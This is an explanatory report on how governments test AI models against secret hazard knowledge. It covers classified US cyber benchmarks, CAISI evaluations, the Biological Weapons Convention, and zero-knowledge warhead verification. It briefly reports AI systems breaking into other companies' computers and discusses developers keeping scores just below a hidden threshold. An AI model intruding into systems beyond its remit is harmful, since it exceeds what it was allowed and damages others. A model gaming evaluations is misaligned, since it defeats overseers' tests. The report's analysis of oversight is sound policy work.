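AI is making such secrets harder to keep. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would cut the time before it discloses critical and high-severity flaws from 90 days to 30. It said that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it was already seeing more rediscovery. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, is cutting its own deadline in stages, from 90 days to 30 by January 2028. Flaws that governments keep secret face the same risk of rediscovery.

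Michael Daniel, who coordinated White House cybersecurity policy under President Obama, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that the American process for retaining flaws must change because AI will soon discover many more of them. The Trump administration has already set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, where AI developers and infrastructure operators can voluntarily work with agencies to validate and fix flaws. The clearinghouse discloses these flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

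However, the agencies involved have mixed interests. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse but must consult the National Security Agency. That agency also exploits flaws to gather intelligence. Executive Order 14409, which created Gold Eagle, also has agencies develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models.

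### What secrecy protects

A government may hide its own weaknesses, its offensive tools, its defensive priorities, or what it knows about other states. Biology and computer security differ on all four.

A state's own weaknesses are the most obvious reason for secrecy in biology. If a government reveals that its vaccines would not work against some pathogen, its population stays vulnerable until somebody has developed, tested and distributed a better vaccine, which may take years. Keeping the weakness secret may therefore protect the public. Software vendors can often fix a flaw in weeks, so a government can make its own computers safer by disclosing it. If the government keeps the flaw secret, the public usually stays exposed for as long as the government wants to use it.

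States have much more reason to classify offensive cyber tools than biological ones. No treaty bans states from having exploits, and an exploit loses much of its value once the target's owner knows about the flaw it uses. Most states have renounced biological weapons, so they have no lawful biological arsenal to protect. They may still want to hide records of past programmes, because other states or terrorists could use the information.

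A country's defensive priorities can be sensitive even when the hazards themselves are publicly known. If a country stockpiles medicines for only some diseases, or installs detectors that recognise only certain agents, an attacker who knows this can choose a different agent. Similarly, an intruder who knows a network's detection rules can choose a method they don't cover. When DHS classifies its estimates of likelihood and impact, it partly hides where it thinks the country needs protection. A hazard model that gave those estimates to a rival would reveal the country's priorities even if it left out all technical details of attacks.

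Finally, intelligence about other states can reveal its own source. Suppose an American model contains an unusually precise estimate of how often one step in a foreign weapons programme failed. The foreign government might recognise the figure and work out which laboratory, official or computer network it came from. A government might therefore refuse to share such an estimate with a rival even if it would not help an attacker.

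### Secret research for defence

Scientists sometimes do work that resembles making biological weapons to learn how to defend against them. This work causes suspicion when a government keeps it secret.

Shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it without live pathogens. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercially available equipment to find out how easily somebody could build one unnoticed. A third team planned to recreate a modified pathogen that Russian scientists had already described in print, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it. American officials said the projects were defensive and legal. Critics replied that the United States would have been alarmed to discover similar projects elsewhere.

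In the last case, the existence of the modified pathogen was public, and the secret would have been whether the vaccine stopped it. A biological hazard model would need that kind of fact, which would be very useful to defenders but would also help an attacker choose a pathogen.

States have good reason to distrust secret biological work. The Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme running for about two decades after it signed the treaty banning such weapons, with tens of thousands of staff at dozens of sites. A rival can't easily distinguish secret defensive research from such a programme. If a government announced that it had a classified model of how biological attacks succeed, a rival might reasonably ask what experiments had produced the numbers.

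Releasing the numbers could make this worse. A detailed result might prove that the experiments took place and show how far they went, without revealing their purpose. So a government may fear that sharing a good hazard model would look like evidence of a weapons programme.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention allows

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke, came into force in 1975 and has about 189 parties. It applies to a shared hazard model in three ways.

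Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities not justified by protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. A state may have a mathematical model, because a model is neither an agent nor a weapon. It is less clear whether a state may run the experiments needed to fill in missing numbers, because permission to keep the agents involved depends on their types and quantities and on the purpose of the work.

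Article III forbids states to transfer the banned items to anyone, or to help any state, group of states or international organisation in any way to make or acquire them. A detailed account of how to overcome the difficulties in an attack might count as help, and the article has no exception for models that governments share to make AI safer. Government lawyers would therefore have to ask how much the hazard model itself would help a weapons programme. An upper bound on how often an attack succeeds would be easier to defend than an explanation of how to make it succeed more often.

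**Article X** commits states to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses of biology, and gives them a right to take part in it. Keeping AI systems from helping terrorists is a peaceful purpose, so a government could cite this article when it asks to see a hazard model. But the article doesn't oblige another state to hand over any particular document.

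Governments have argued for decades about how Articles III and X relate. Some developing countries say that Western export controls deny them technology that Article X entitles them to. Western governments generally reply that they need the controls to meet their Article III obligations. A request for a hazard model would probably restart this argument. The convention has no inspectorate to help settle it because negotiations on a verification protocol failed in 2001.

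### Does it matter, if most biology is published?

A team without security clearances could still write much of a biological hazard model, including most of the material on how diseases spread and how vaccines work. Most biological knowledge is in journals, American officials are not allowed to classify most basic research, and capable language models have been trained on a large part of the open literature.

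This is a good reason to start with open sources. But the share of facts that are public is a poor measure of how much dangerous knowledge is public, because an attacker also needs to know which facts to combine.

Suppose an attack has five stages and the open literature describes six options for each. There are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible combinations. If only 12 of them work, or one in 648, a list of those 12 would save an attacker a great deal of trial and error. A state that had tested the combinations could classify the list even though every option in it was already public.

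AI weakens this kind of secrecy. A capable model can read the literature, rule out many combinations and suggest which to try, so it may reconstruct part of the list. It is less likely to reconstruct an unpublished experimental result, especially a surprising one.

In an example from the history of the atomic bomb, scientists in the United States voluntarily withheld a paper in 1940 on how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would be an excellent material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it for key experiments. Scientists in both countries knew about nuclear fission and could do the experiment, so secrecy protected little more than the correct measurement.

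A biological hazard model could depend as heavily on one result as the earlier three-step example did on the chance of completing its last step.

The choice of what to withhold can also reveal information. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals were publishing few articles on the atomic nucleus in 1940 and 1941, and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret. If a government contributed to every branch of a shared hazard model except one, its rivals might draw a similar conclusion about the missing branch.

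Secrecy can also keep knowledge from people on a government's own side. Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American government's uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of a British report on whether an atomic bomb was feasible. This probably contributed to a significant delay in the American effort. Similarly, AI developers without clearances today may not test for a hazard that people in their own government know about.

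The German mistake suggests a worse problem for a model that rivals share. A team that relies on open sources may enter a wrong number, and a government with secret test results may notice. Correcting the number would reveal what the government knows, so the government might say nothing, particularly if it thought the error gave it an advantage. Other states would then keep certifying AI systems relative to a model that this government knew was wrong.

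## How do governments test AI systems against secret hazard knowledge today?

Governments already test AI systems against secret knowledge about attacks. They can do this with a hazard set, which is a collection of tasks or questions, instead of a hazard model. Evaluators give the system the tasks, count how many it gets right, and compare the result with a threshold. Only the evaluators have to see the tasks. Everyone else has to decide how much to trust the verdict, if the government releases one.

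A verdict of this kind is much weaker than a certificate, because a test covers only the tasks that somebody thought of.

### A classified benchmark for cyberattacks

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified process for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director.

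The same departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

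The "covered" label means that a model is good at things that matter in cybersecurity. Those abilities could help attackers, defenders or both, so a covered model isn't necessarily unsafe. The order uses the label mainly to decide who gets early access, and doesn't set a standard that a model must meet before release.

Cyber capability also differs from uplift, which depends on what attackers can already do without the model.

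The order has nothing on biology. A model could give excellent advice about pathogens and still fall below the threshold.

Officials are to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not provide for sharing them with the public or foreign governments.

Because the framework is voluntary, the government may not see every model that matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part, that officials could define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could become targets.

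### What has happened since the deadline

The deadline was 1 August, and on 3 August a White House official said the framework was final. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

CNA's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* reports that the official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. More than a month later, the White House had still not released the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

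Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, went to court to enforce a freedom of information request, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group asked only for unclassified material. According to TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, it wanted the text of the framework, the names of participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for granting or denying access to frontier models. It feared that officials could speed up reviews for companies the White House likes. A spokesman replied that unclassified material isn't necessarily released to everyone.

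The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So the government is keeping both the rules of the testing process and the hazard knowledge used in it secret.

The tests may also have a narrow scope. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software. If so, attackers could use a model that nobody has assessed under the framework.

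Six companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the administration in September covering their own controls, and on 3 December they met officials to set dates. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls described there are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, not to stop them from giving dangerous help to people who ask for it.

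### The civilian centre that stopped publishing

Before the order, the main American body for testing AI models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI covers more than the order's benchmark because it evaluates models for biological and chemical weapons risks as well as cyber risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

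In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It already had renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026).

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. An evaluator who tests the ordinary version may learn only that it refuses to answer. The altered version shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model. But its score doesn't measure how much the released product helps most users, who do face the safeguards.

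The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where evaluators from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This matters because a question can itself be secret. Asking a model whether a certain method would work may show that the government takes the method seriously. The evaluator may also need classified results to know whether the answer is right, as with the secret third step in the earlier example. CAISI has also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluation methods that keep data confidential.

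Developers may still see some of the tests. Microsoft said it would develop shared datasets and workflows with government scientists for testing its models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Shared data can help a company fix problems, but a test the company has already seen provides weaker evidence about its next model.

The White House halted the centre's public work a month after the new agreements. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said the national cyber director and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. The White House also had it remove its announcement of the May agreements.

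The centre had still not resumed publication in November, after the 60-day deadline had passed, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. By then its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it had no permanent director. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could let politics affect the findings. Others think that closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

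The centre's legal position is also weak because no statute establishes it. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Partners still publish some results. Scale AI has published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the questions as realistic, with ambiguous uses, so a good answer could help either an honest chemist or somebody planning harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best models answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use.

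Scale's researchers wanted to learn how much uplift a model can give a novice. Accuracy measures only part of this, because it leaves out how well the novice would do without the model and the tacit skill that laboratory work requires.

Scale also says that it held out the test data so that models could not have learned the answers in training. This reason for secrecy has nothing to do with national security, since a test on any subject would lose its value if the models had already seen it.

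### What Britain publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of the American centre, which gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News. The UK institute is also more open about its cyber results, and publishes scores for how far successive models get in a simulated attack on a computer network.

The institute can design a simulated network with familiar kinds of weaknesses, so a score on it needn't reveal any flaw that a British agency is keeping for its own use. But the simulation may differ from the networks that attackers care about. A real target may have staff who notice the intruder, or kinds of flaws that the designers left out.

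Evaluators can test a model's cyber skills on a fictional company's computers, but they have no simulated human body that behaves like a real one. To test its knowledge of biology, they mostly have to ask questions, and a good set of questions about dangerous biology may itself be hazardous. In 2024 the institute reported that several models had answered more than 600 private questions on biology and chemistry about as well as people with PhD-level training. It did not publish the questions or name the models.

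National institutes have also tested models together. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model, and later an OpenAI model, before release. They published reports on both exercises, which covered biological and cyber capabilities. In 2025 an international network of such institutes ran an exercise on AI agents, using published tests for the cybersecurity part. The network doesn't appear to have run a joint exercise on biological risk. China didn't take part in any of the joint exercises.

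These exercises show that allies can compare results without pooling everything. Each institute can run its own private questions and share only the scores. But Britain and the United States had already shared intelligence for decades, so their example is weak evidence of what either would show China.

### Should the tests be secret?

The order's critics object mainly that nobody outside the security agencies can check the tests. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The order itself has the director set the threshold but is less clear about who applies it to a particular model. If the federation's reading is right, a mistake in the standard could easily go unnoticed, because the same official would be responsible for setting the standard and for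 noticing its mistakes.

The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, act as third-party assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff with relevant experience, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

This would probably catch some errors. It would be less useful to a foreign government because the centres work under contract to the American defence department.

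Secrecy also makes failures hard to explain. Protect Democracy complains that after an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, outsiders can't tell whether officials failed to complete a review, used outdated tests or skipped some checks. Without knowing which, they can't judge whether the process has improved.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks themselves. If a benchmark includes a real flaw that nobody has fixed, publishing the task would reveal the flaw to attackers. A list of tasks may also show which attacks the government fears most, and a published task soon stops being a fair test.

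The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. A developer who knew exactly where it was could keep a model's test score just below it, perhaps without making the model less capable in practice. Most regulators accept this risk and publish their limits because people can't follow or criticise a rule they haven't seen.

None of these arguments justifies keeping the framework's text secret. Knowing that a company has the right to withdraw, or how trusted partners are chosen, would not help anyone attack a computer.

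Semafor's columnist accepts that secret tests don't inspire confidence, and notes that drug approvals and car safety tests work differently. That comparison applies less well to the test tasks than to the framework. The government can publish crash-test data because knowing how a car crumples doesn't help anyone cause a crash, but a detailed account of how a model broke into one network might help someone break into another.

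The columnist also suggests that the real purpose is to give the American government a head start, which could help with both offence and defence. This is a reasonable aim for a national government, but it makes the arrangement less reassuring to others. The NSA exploits software flaws itself, and a rival will notice that it may get up to 30 days with a model that is unusually good at finding them.

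### What a foreign government can learn from the verdict

If the United States told a foreign government that it had tested a model and found it below the threshold, the foreign government would not know where the threshold was or which attacks the test covered. It would learn nothing about biology from the order's benchmark. It would also need evidence that the tested model was the one in use.

Even a stronger announcement, that the model had failed every task, would be hard to interpret without the number of tasks. If there were 30, a model that succeeds at one task in ten would have about a 4% chance of failing them all, since 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. If there were 300, a model that succeeds at one task in a hundred would have about a 5% chance. Failing all 300 is therefore evidence of a success rate about ten times lower than failing all 30. The government could publish the number without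 revealing any hazard, but the calculation also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the attacks that matter, which a rival can't check without seeing them.

A foreign government also has to consider whether officials report test results honestly. In a hypothetical example, it thinks there is a 40% chance that an American model would seriously help attackers. Honest officials would flag 90% of the models that would do so and 10% of those that wouldn't, while dishonest officials would clear every model regardless of the result. The table gives the foreign government's estimate of that chance after the Americans clear the model.

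| Chance that the officials are honest | Chance that the cleared model would seriously help attackers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 0% | 40% |

In the third row, for instance, a dangerous model has a 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 chance of being cleared, and a harmless one has a 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 chance. The estimated chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore (0.4 × 0.55) / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.95), or about 28%. The test is equally accurate in every row, but it loses most of its value if the reader doubts the people reporting the result.

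A warning that a model is dangerous is easier to believe than an assurance that it is safe. In this example, only honest officials flag models, so a flagged model has about an 86% chance of being dangerous, however much the foreign government distrusts the Americans. Unfortunately, an agreement between rivals depends on assurances, because each side wants to hear that the other's systems are safe.

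Even a genuine warning can be hard for outsiders to interpret. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A government that restricts one of its own leading companies seems to be giving up something valuable, which normally makes its concern more credible. But the administration was also in a public dispute with Anthropic, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. A foreign observer who couldn't see the test results would have had trouble telling how much the decision was motivated by danger.

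A foreign government can test some American models without relying on American officials. Chinese evaluators, for example, can test any publicly available model with their own secret questions, and if the developer publishes the model's weights, they can also remove its safeguards. To test an unreleased model, or the unsafeguarded version of a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, they would need the developer's cooperation and probably the American government's permission.

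## How do arms inspectors confirm what an object is without learning its design?

A foreign government that is told only the verdict of a secret AI test faces a problem that arms control scientists have worked on since the 1990s. One country wants to show another that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, so that destroying the warhead counts under a treaty, without revealing how the warhead works. The warhead's owner is the *host*, and the visitor checking it is the *inspector*.

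The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, equipment and procedures that process secret measurements and show only an agreed result, often pass or fail.

### Why the radiation is secret

An inspector can't tell a warhead from a good dummy by looking at the container. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) points out that the host could dismantle a mock-up and keep the real weapon at a secret location. Radiation is much harder to fake than a container. Each isotope of plutonium or uranium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a neutron beam passing through a warhead weakens in a pattern that depends on the materials and their arrangement.

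Anything that identifies the warhead this well also reveals a lot about it. A full measurement may show which isotopes it contains, how much of each, and how the designers arranged them. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that design information could help other states or terrorists develop nuclear weapons. Such information could also let an adversary model the weapon more precisely, which might make the host less confident in its deterrent.

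Disclosure may also be illegal. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms*, many people argue that Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibit it. Those articles forbid nuclear-armed states to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and forbid those other states to accept such help. The host therefore can't solve the problem just by trusting an inspector from a country without nuclear weapons.

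### Inside an information barrier

A typical inspection with a barrier would go like this:

1. The two governments agree in advance on what the equipment will measure and what counts as a pass.
2. The inspector checks the equipment on a harmless radioactive source with known properties.
3. The host brings in the item, usually in a closed container, and places it in front of a radiation detector.
4. The detector sends its signal to a processor in a sealed, shielded box. Neither side can see the raw data.
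5. The processor applies the agreed rule and turns on a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.
6. The equipment erases the measurement.

The governments have to fix the rule before the inspection because an inspector who could keep changing it could learn a secret even from a pass or fail light. Suppose the barrier reports whether an item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. An inspector who could choose a new threshold after each answer could halve the range of possible masses every time. Ten answers would narrow the range by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

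### Attributes and templates

An *attribute test* checks whether the item has agreed properties, such as containing plutonium and having more than a minimum mass of it. A *template test* checks whether the item matches a reference object that both sides accept as genuine.

| | Attribute test | Template test |
|---|---|---|
| What the equipment checks | Whether measurements pass agreed thresholds | Whether the item's radiation fingerprint matches the reference |
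| What the parties need | Thresholds that are safe to disclose | A genuine reference warhead, or a trustworthy measurement of one |
| Main weakness | The host knows exactly what will pass | A fake reference makes every later match worthless |

The physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared the two methods in a 2012 conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They explain that attribute tests are easier to cheat because, once the parties have set the thresholds, the host knows which diversions of material the inspector will miss. If the threshold is two units of plutonium and the warhead contains five, the host can remove three and still pass.

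A template test would probably catch this and can also distinguish one type of warhead from another. But most governments have preferred attribute tests because these can work without classified items as references.

To use a template, the inspector needs some reason to believe that the reference object is a real warhead. The usual suggestion is to take the reference from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random. To cheat, the host would have to put dummies on a large share of its missiles, which would weaken its own forces. Somebody then has to guard the reference, or a stored measurement of it, so that neither side can replace it.

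The best-known attribute project was the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency ran from 1996 to 2002. It aimed to let the agency's inspectors monitor material from dismantled weapons without learning classified details. According to Glaser and colleagues, it confirmed only three attributes: the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass, and limits on the mix of isotopes.

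In a related demonstration at Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists used an attribute system with an information barrier on a classified plutonium component while a Russian delegation watched. The basic method therefore worked on a real weapon part, but the initiative ended without an agreement to put the equipment into use. The Americans were also measuring their own component with their own equipment, so the demonstration did not address most of the reasons for distrust.

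### Two sides that distrust the same box

The host wants *security certification*, which is assurance that the equipment discloses nothing beyond the agreed result, for example through a hidden transmitter. The inspector wants *authentication*, which is assurance that the equipment and the reference data are genuine and that the results are accurate. A hidden switch could, for example, make the green light come on for every object.

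It is hard to satisfy both the host and the inspector, because each wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private and only one can be. Glaser and colleagues note that the equipment will probably stay with the host before an inspection, which gives the host opportunities to tamper with it. If the inspector kept it instead, the host would worry that the inspector had tampered with it. The inspector also can't take the equipment home afterwards if it has processed secret data, because some of the data might still be in its memory.

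Joint design is the most obvious remedy. The American Physical Society's 2015 newsletter article *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports the argument that if both countries develop a fairly simple system together, each will know what should be inside the equipment when it arrives.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began a project that tried to let inspectors confirm what an object is without learning its design. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norway played a nuclear-armed host and Britain played a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead, because Norway had no warheads and Britain couldn't show it one. The two countries developed a prototype barrier that recognised the source and showed the result with lights.

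The project showed that a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one could design such a device together without exchanging weapon secrets. By the end of the exercises, the two countries had not fully solved authentication or security certification. Britain and Norway are close allies, so neither had much reason to hide anything in the device.

**Random choice** doesn't require either side to act in good faith. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies n copies of the instrument. The host takes apart n − 2 of them, chosen at random, to look for tampering, and the parties use the other two. If the inspector has tampered with two copies, the chance that those two are the ones left is 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies.

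This figure assumes that the inspector needs both surviving copies to be tampered with. A single tampered copy out of ten would have a 20% chance of surviving, and might be enough to leak a secret. The host could reduce the risk by asking for more copies, but somebody would have to pay for the instruments the host destroys.

Tampering is easier to find in simple electronics. According to Kowitt and colleagues, a modern digital barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Nobody can currently prove that such a chip contains no undeclared circuits.

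In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Glaser proposed using 1980s processors instead. These processors have larger parts, and their makers had no reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection. Kowitt and colleagues reply that old computers still run software, which somebody has to authenticate.

Their own barrier consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each around a centimetre in size. It has no software or digital chips. The full detector signal reaches only 15 of the components. The rest handle timing signals or counts, and the inspector reads the final count from a row of lights.

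In a test at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a plate of highly enriched uranium represented the genuine item and a plate of depleted uranium represented a hoax. The researchers sent neutrons at each plate and counted how many passed through at an energy at which uranium-235 strongly absorbs them. They divided that number by the number that passed through at an energy at which neither isotope does. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched plate and 0.482 for the depleted one, a difference of about six standard errors. The inspector would see these counts but never the full spectrum.

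This hoax was easy to detect because the two plates were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The result also comes from only the two days when the neutron source was stable. The researchers haven't yet tested the circuit on a hoax with the right materials in the wrong shape, or worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the neutron source. Still, checking 500 large parts seems much easier than checking millions of tiny ones.

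### Hiding the answer in the detector

All these barriers measure something secret and then try to contain it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted equipment that would never record the secret. Glaser got the idea when he described his problem to a computer scientist over lunch and learned that cryptographers already called what he needed a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a statement is true.

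*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014) describes the best-known version, a template test. The host shines neutrons through the item onto a set of detectors, which count the neutrons that reach them. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count equal to an agreed total minus the count a genuine item would produce.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 and a genuine item lets 300 neutrons through to a particular detector. The host preloads 700 counts. The inspector sees 1,000 and learns that the item matches, but can't tell how much of the total came from the item. If the design let 450 neutrons through instead, the host would preload 550, and the inspector would see the same number. A hoax that lets 380 through gives the following results:

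| Item | Preload | Neutrons through the item | Inspector's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Genuine, different design | 550 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Hoax, with the genuine item's preload | 700 | 380 | 1,080 |
| Hoax, with a preload made to fit it | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |
| Genuine, with the hoax's preload | 620 | 300 | 920 |

The fourth row shows how the host could cheat. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last moment which preloaded detectors to use with which item. Suppose there is one reference warhead and one item to test, which is a hoax. The host prepares a preload of 700 for the reference and 620 for the hoax. Half the time, the inspector assigns them as the host hoped, and both readings are 1,000. Otherwise, the readings are 920 and 1,080, and the inspector discovers the fraud.

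If the host prepares new detectors for each round and the inspector chooses at random, the chance that the cheat goes undetected for five rounds is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston (2015) therefore put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and about 95% after five.

Random noise can make a single reading inconclusive. Neutron counts vary by about the square root of their average, so if a genuine item averages 1,000 counts, each reading is normally uncertain by about 32. A reading of 1,080 is suspicious but doesn't prove a hoax. If the inspector adds up ten readings, the expected total for a genuine item is 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100, so an item that gives 10,800 is almost certainly a hoax.

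The noise could also reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 neutrons from the item would vary, and the readings would vary by about 17 instead of 32. An inspector could square 17 and get roughly 300. So the preload has to vary randomly, as a real neutron count does. The host can achieve this by exposing the detector to neutrons to create the preload.

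The 2012 version hid the count differently. The host set two detectors to the same random starting number from 0 to 7, and each returned to 0 after 7. If a detector started at 5 and the item added 4, it would show 1. An inspector who didn't know the starting number could learn nothing from a single reading, but a genuine item would give the same reading as the reference item. The 2012 version relied on a hypothetical type of detector, whereas the 2014 version can use an existing one.

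### From simulation to metal cubes

The 2014 paper was based on calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reported an experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory.

The detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets. A droplet can turn into a visible bubble when a fast neutron hits it, so anybody can check the total by counting bubbles in a photograph. The tubes contain no electronics that the host could reprogram or the inspector could bug. They also keep their bubbles between exposures, so they can be preloaded with bubbles.

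The "warhead" was an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. The researchers placed seven preloaded detectors behind it and aimed for a total of 1,191 bubbles in each, added up over ten runs. They then tried the genuine arrangement and four hoaxes:

- The genuine arrangement gave readings consistent with noise. Noise alone would produce a deviation at least that large about 47% of the time.
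- A mirror image, an arrangement with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing were all obvious. The corresponding probability was far below one in a trillion for each.
- An arrangement with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one was harder to detect, with a probability of 1.3%.

If the parties had agreed to reject an item only when the probability was below 1%, the last hoax would have passed. Philippe and colleagues suggest repeating the test or using a stricter criterion in such cases. A stricter criterion lets fewer hoaxes pass but also rejects more genuine items.

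Philippe and colleagues also calculated how well a host could cheat with several items. Suppose there are n items, including the reference, and a hoax with the wrong preload passes with probability β. The host does best when every item except the reference is a hoax with a matching preload. The chance of escaping detection is then at most 1/n + β(1 − 1/n), which is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 for ten items and a β of 0.1. The researchers think an 81% chance of being caught may be enough to deter a government, and the inspector can raise it by testing again.

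The experiment is good evidence that preloading works as a physical method, but weaker evidence that it would work on warheads, because it used no nuclear material and tested the items from only one direction with neutrons of one energy. The full protocol lets the inspector choose among several directions and energies, which would make it harder to build a successful hoax.

### What the zero-knowledge protocol leaves unsolved

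Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the 2014 proposal in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*. They liked the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful with other types of equipment, but they were less convinced that the comparison with cryptography holds.

Their most basic objection is that items can match without being warheads. If the host presents only empty containers, they will all match perfectly. The inspector still needs a genuine reference, and in this protocol the reference warhead has to be present at every inspection. Somebody has to guard a real warhead between inspections, perhaps for years, in a way that satisfies both governments.

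Mistakes can also expose the secret. In the earlier example, if the neutron source failed to switch on, the detector would show its preload of 700, and the inspector could subtract it from 1,000. If the host placed the item slightly to one side, the edges of its parts would appear as counts that were too high or too low. A constant error of 5 counts is easy to miss in one inspection, where the noise is 32, but it could become visible later if the inspector averages 400 readings, which reduces the noise to 1.6.

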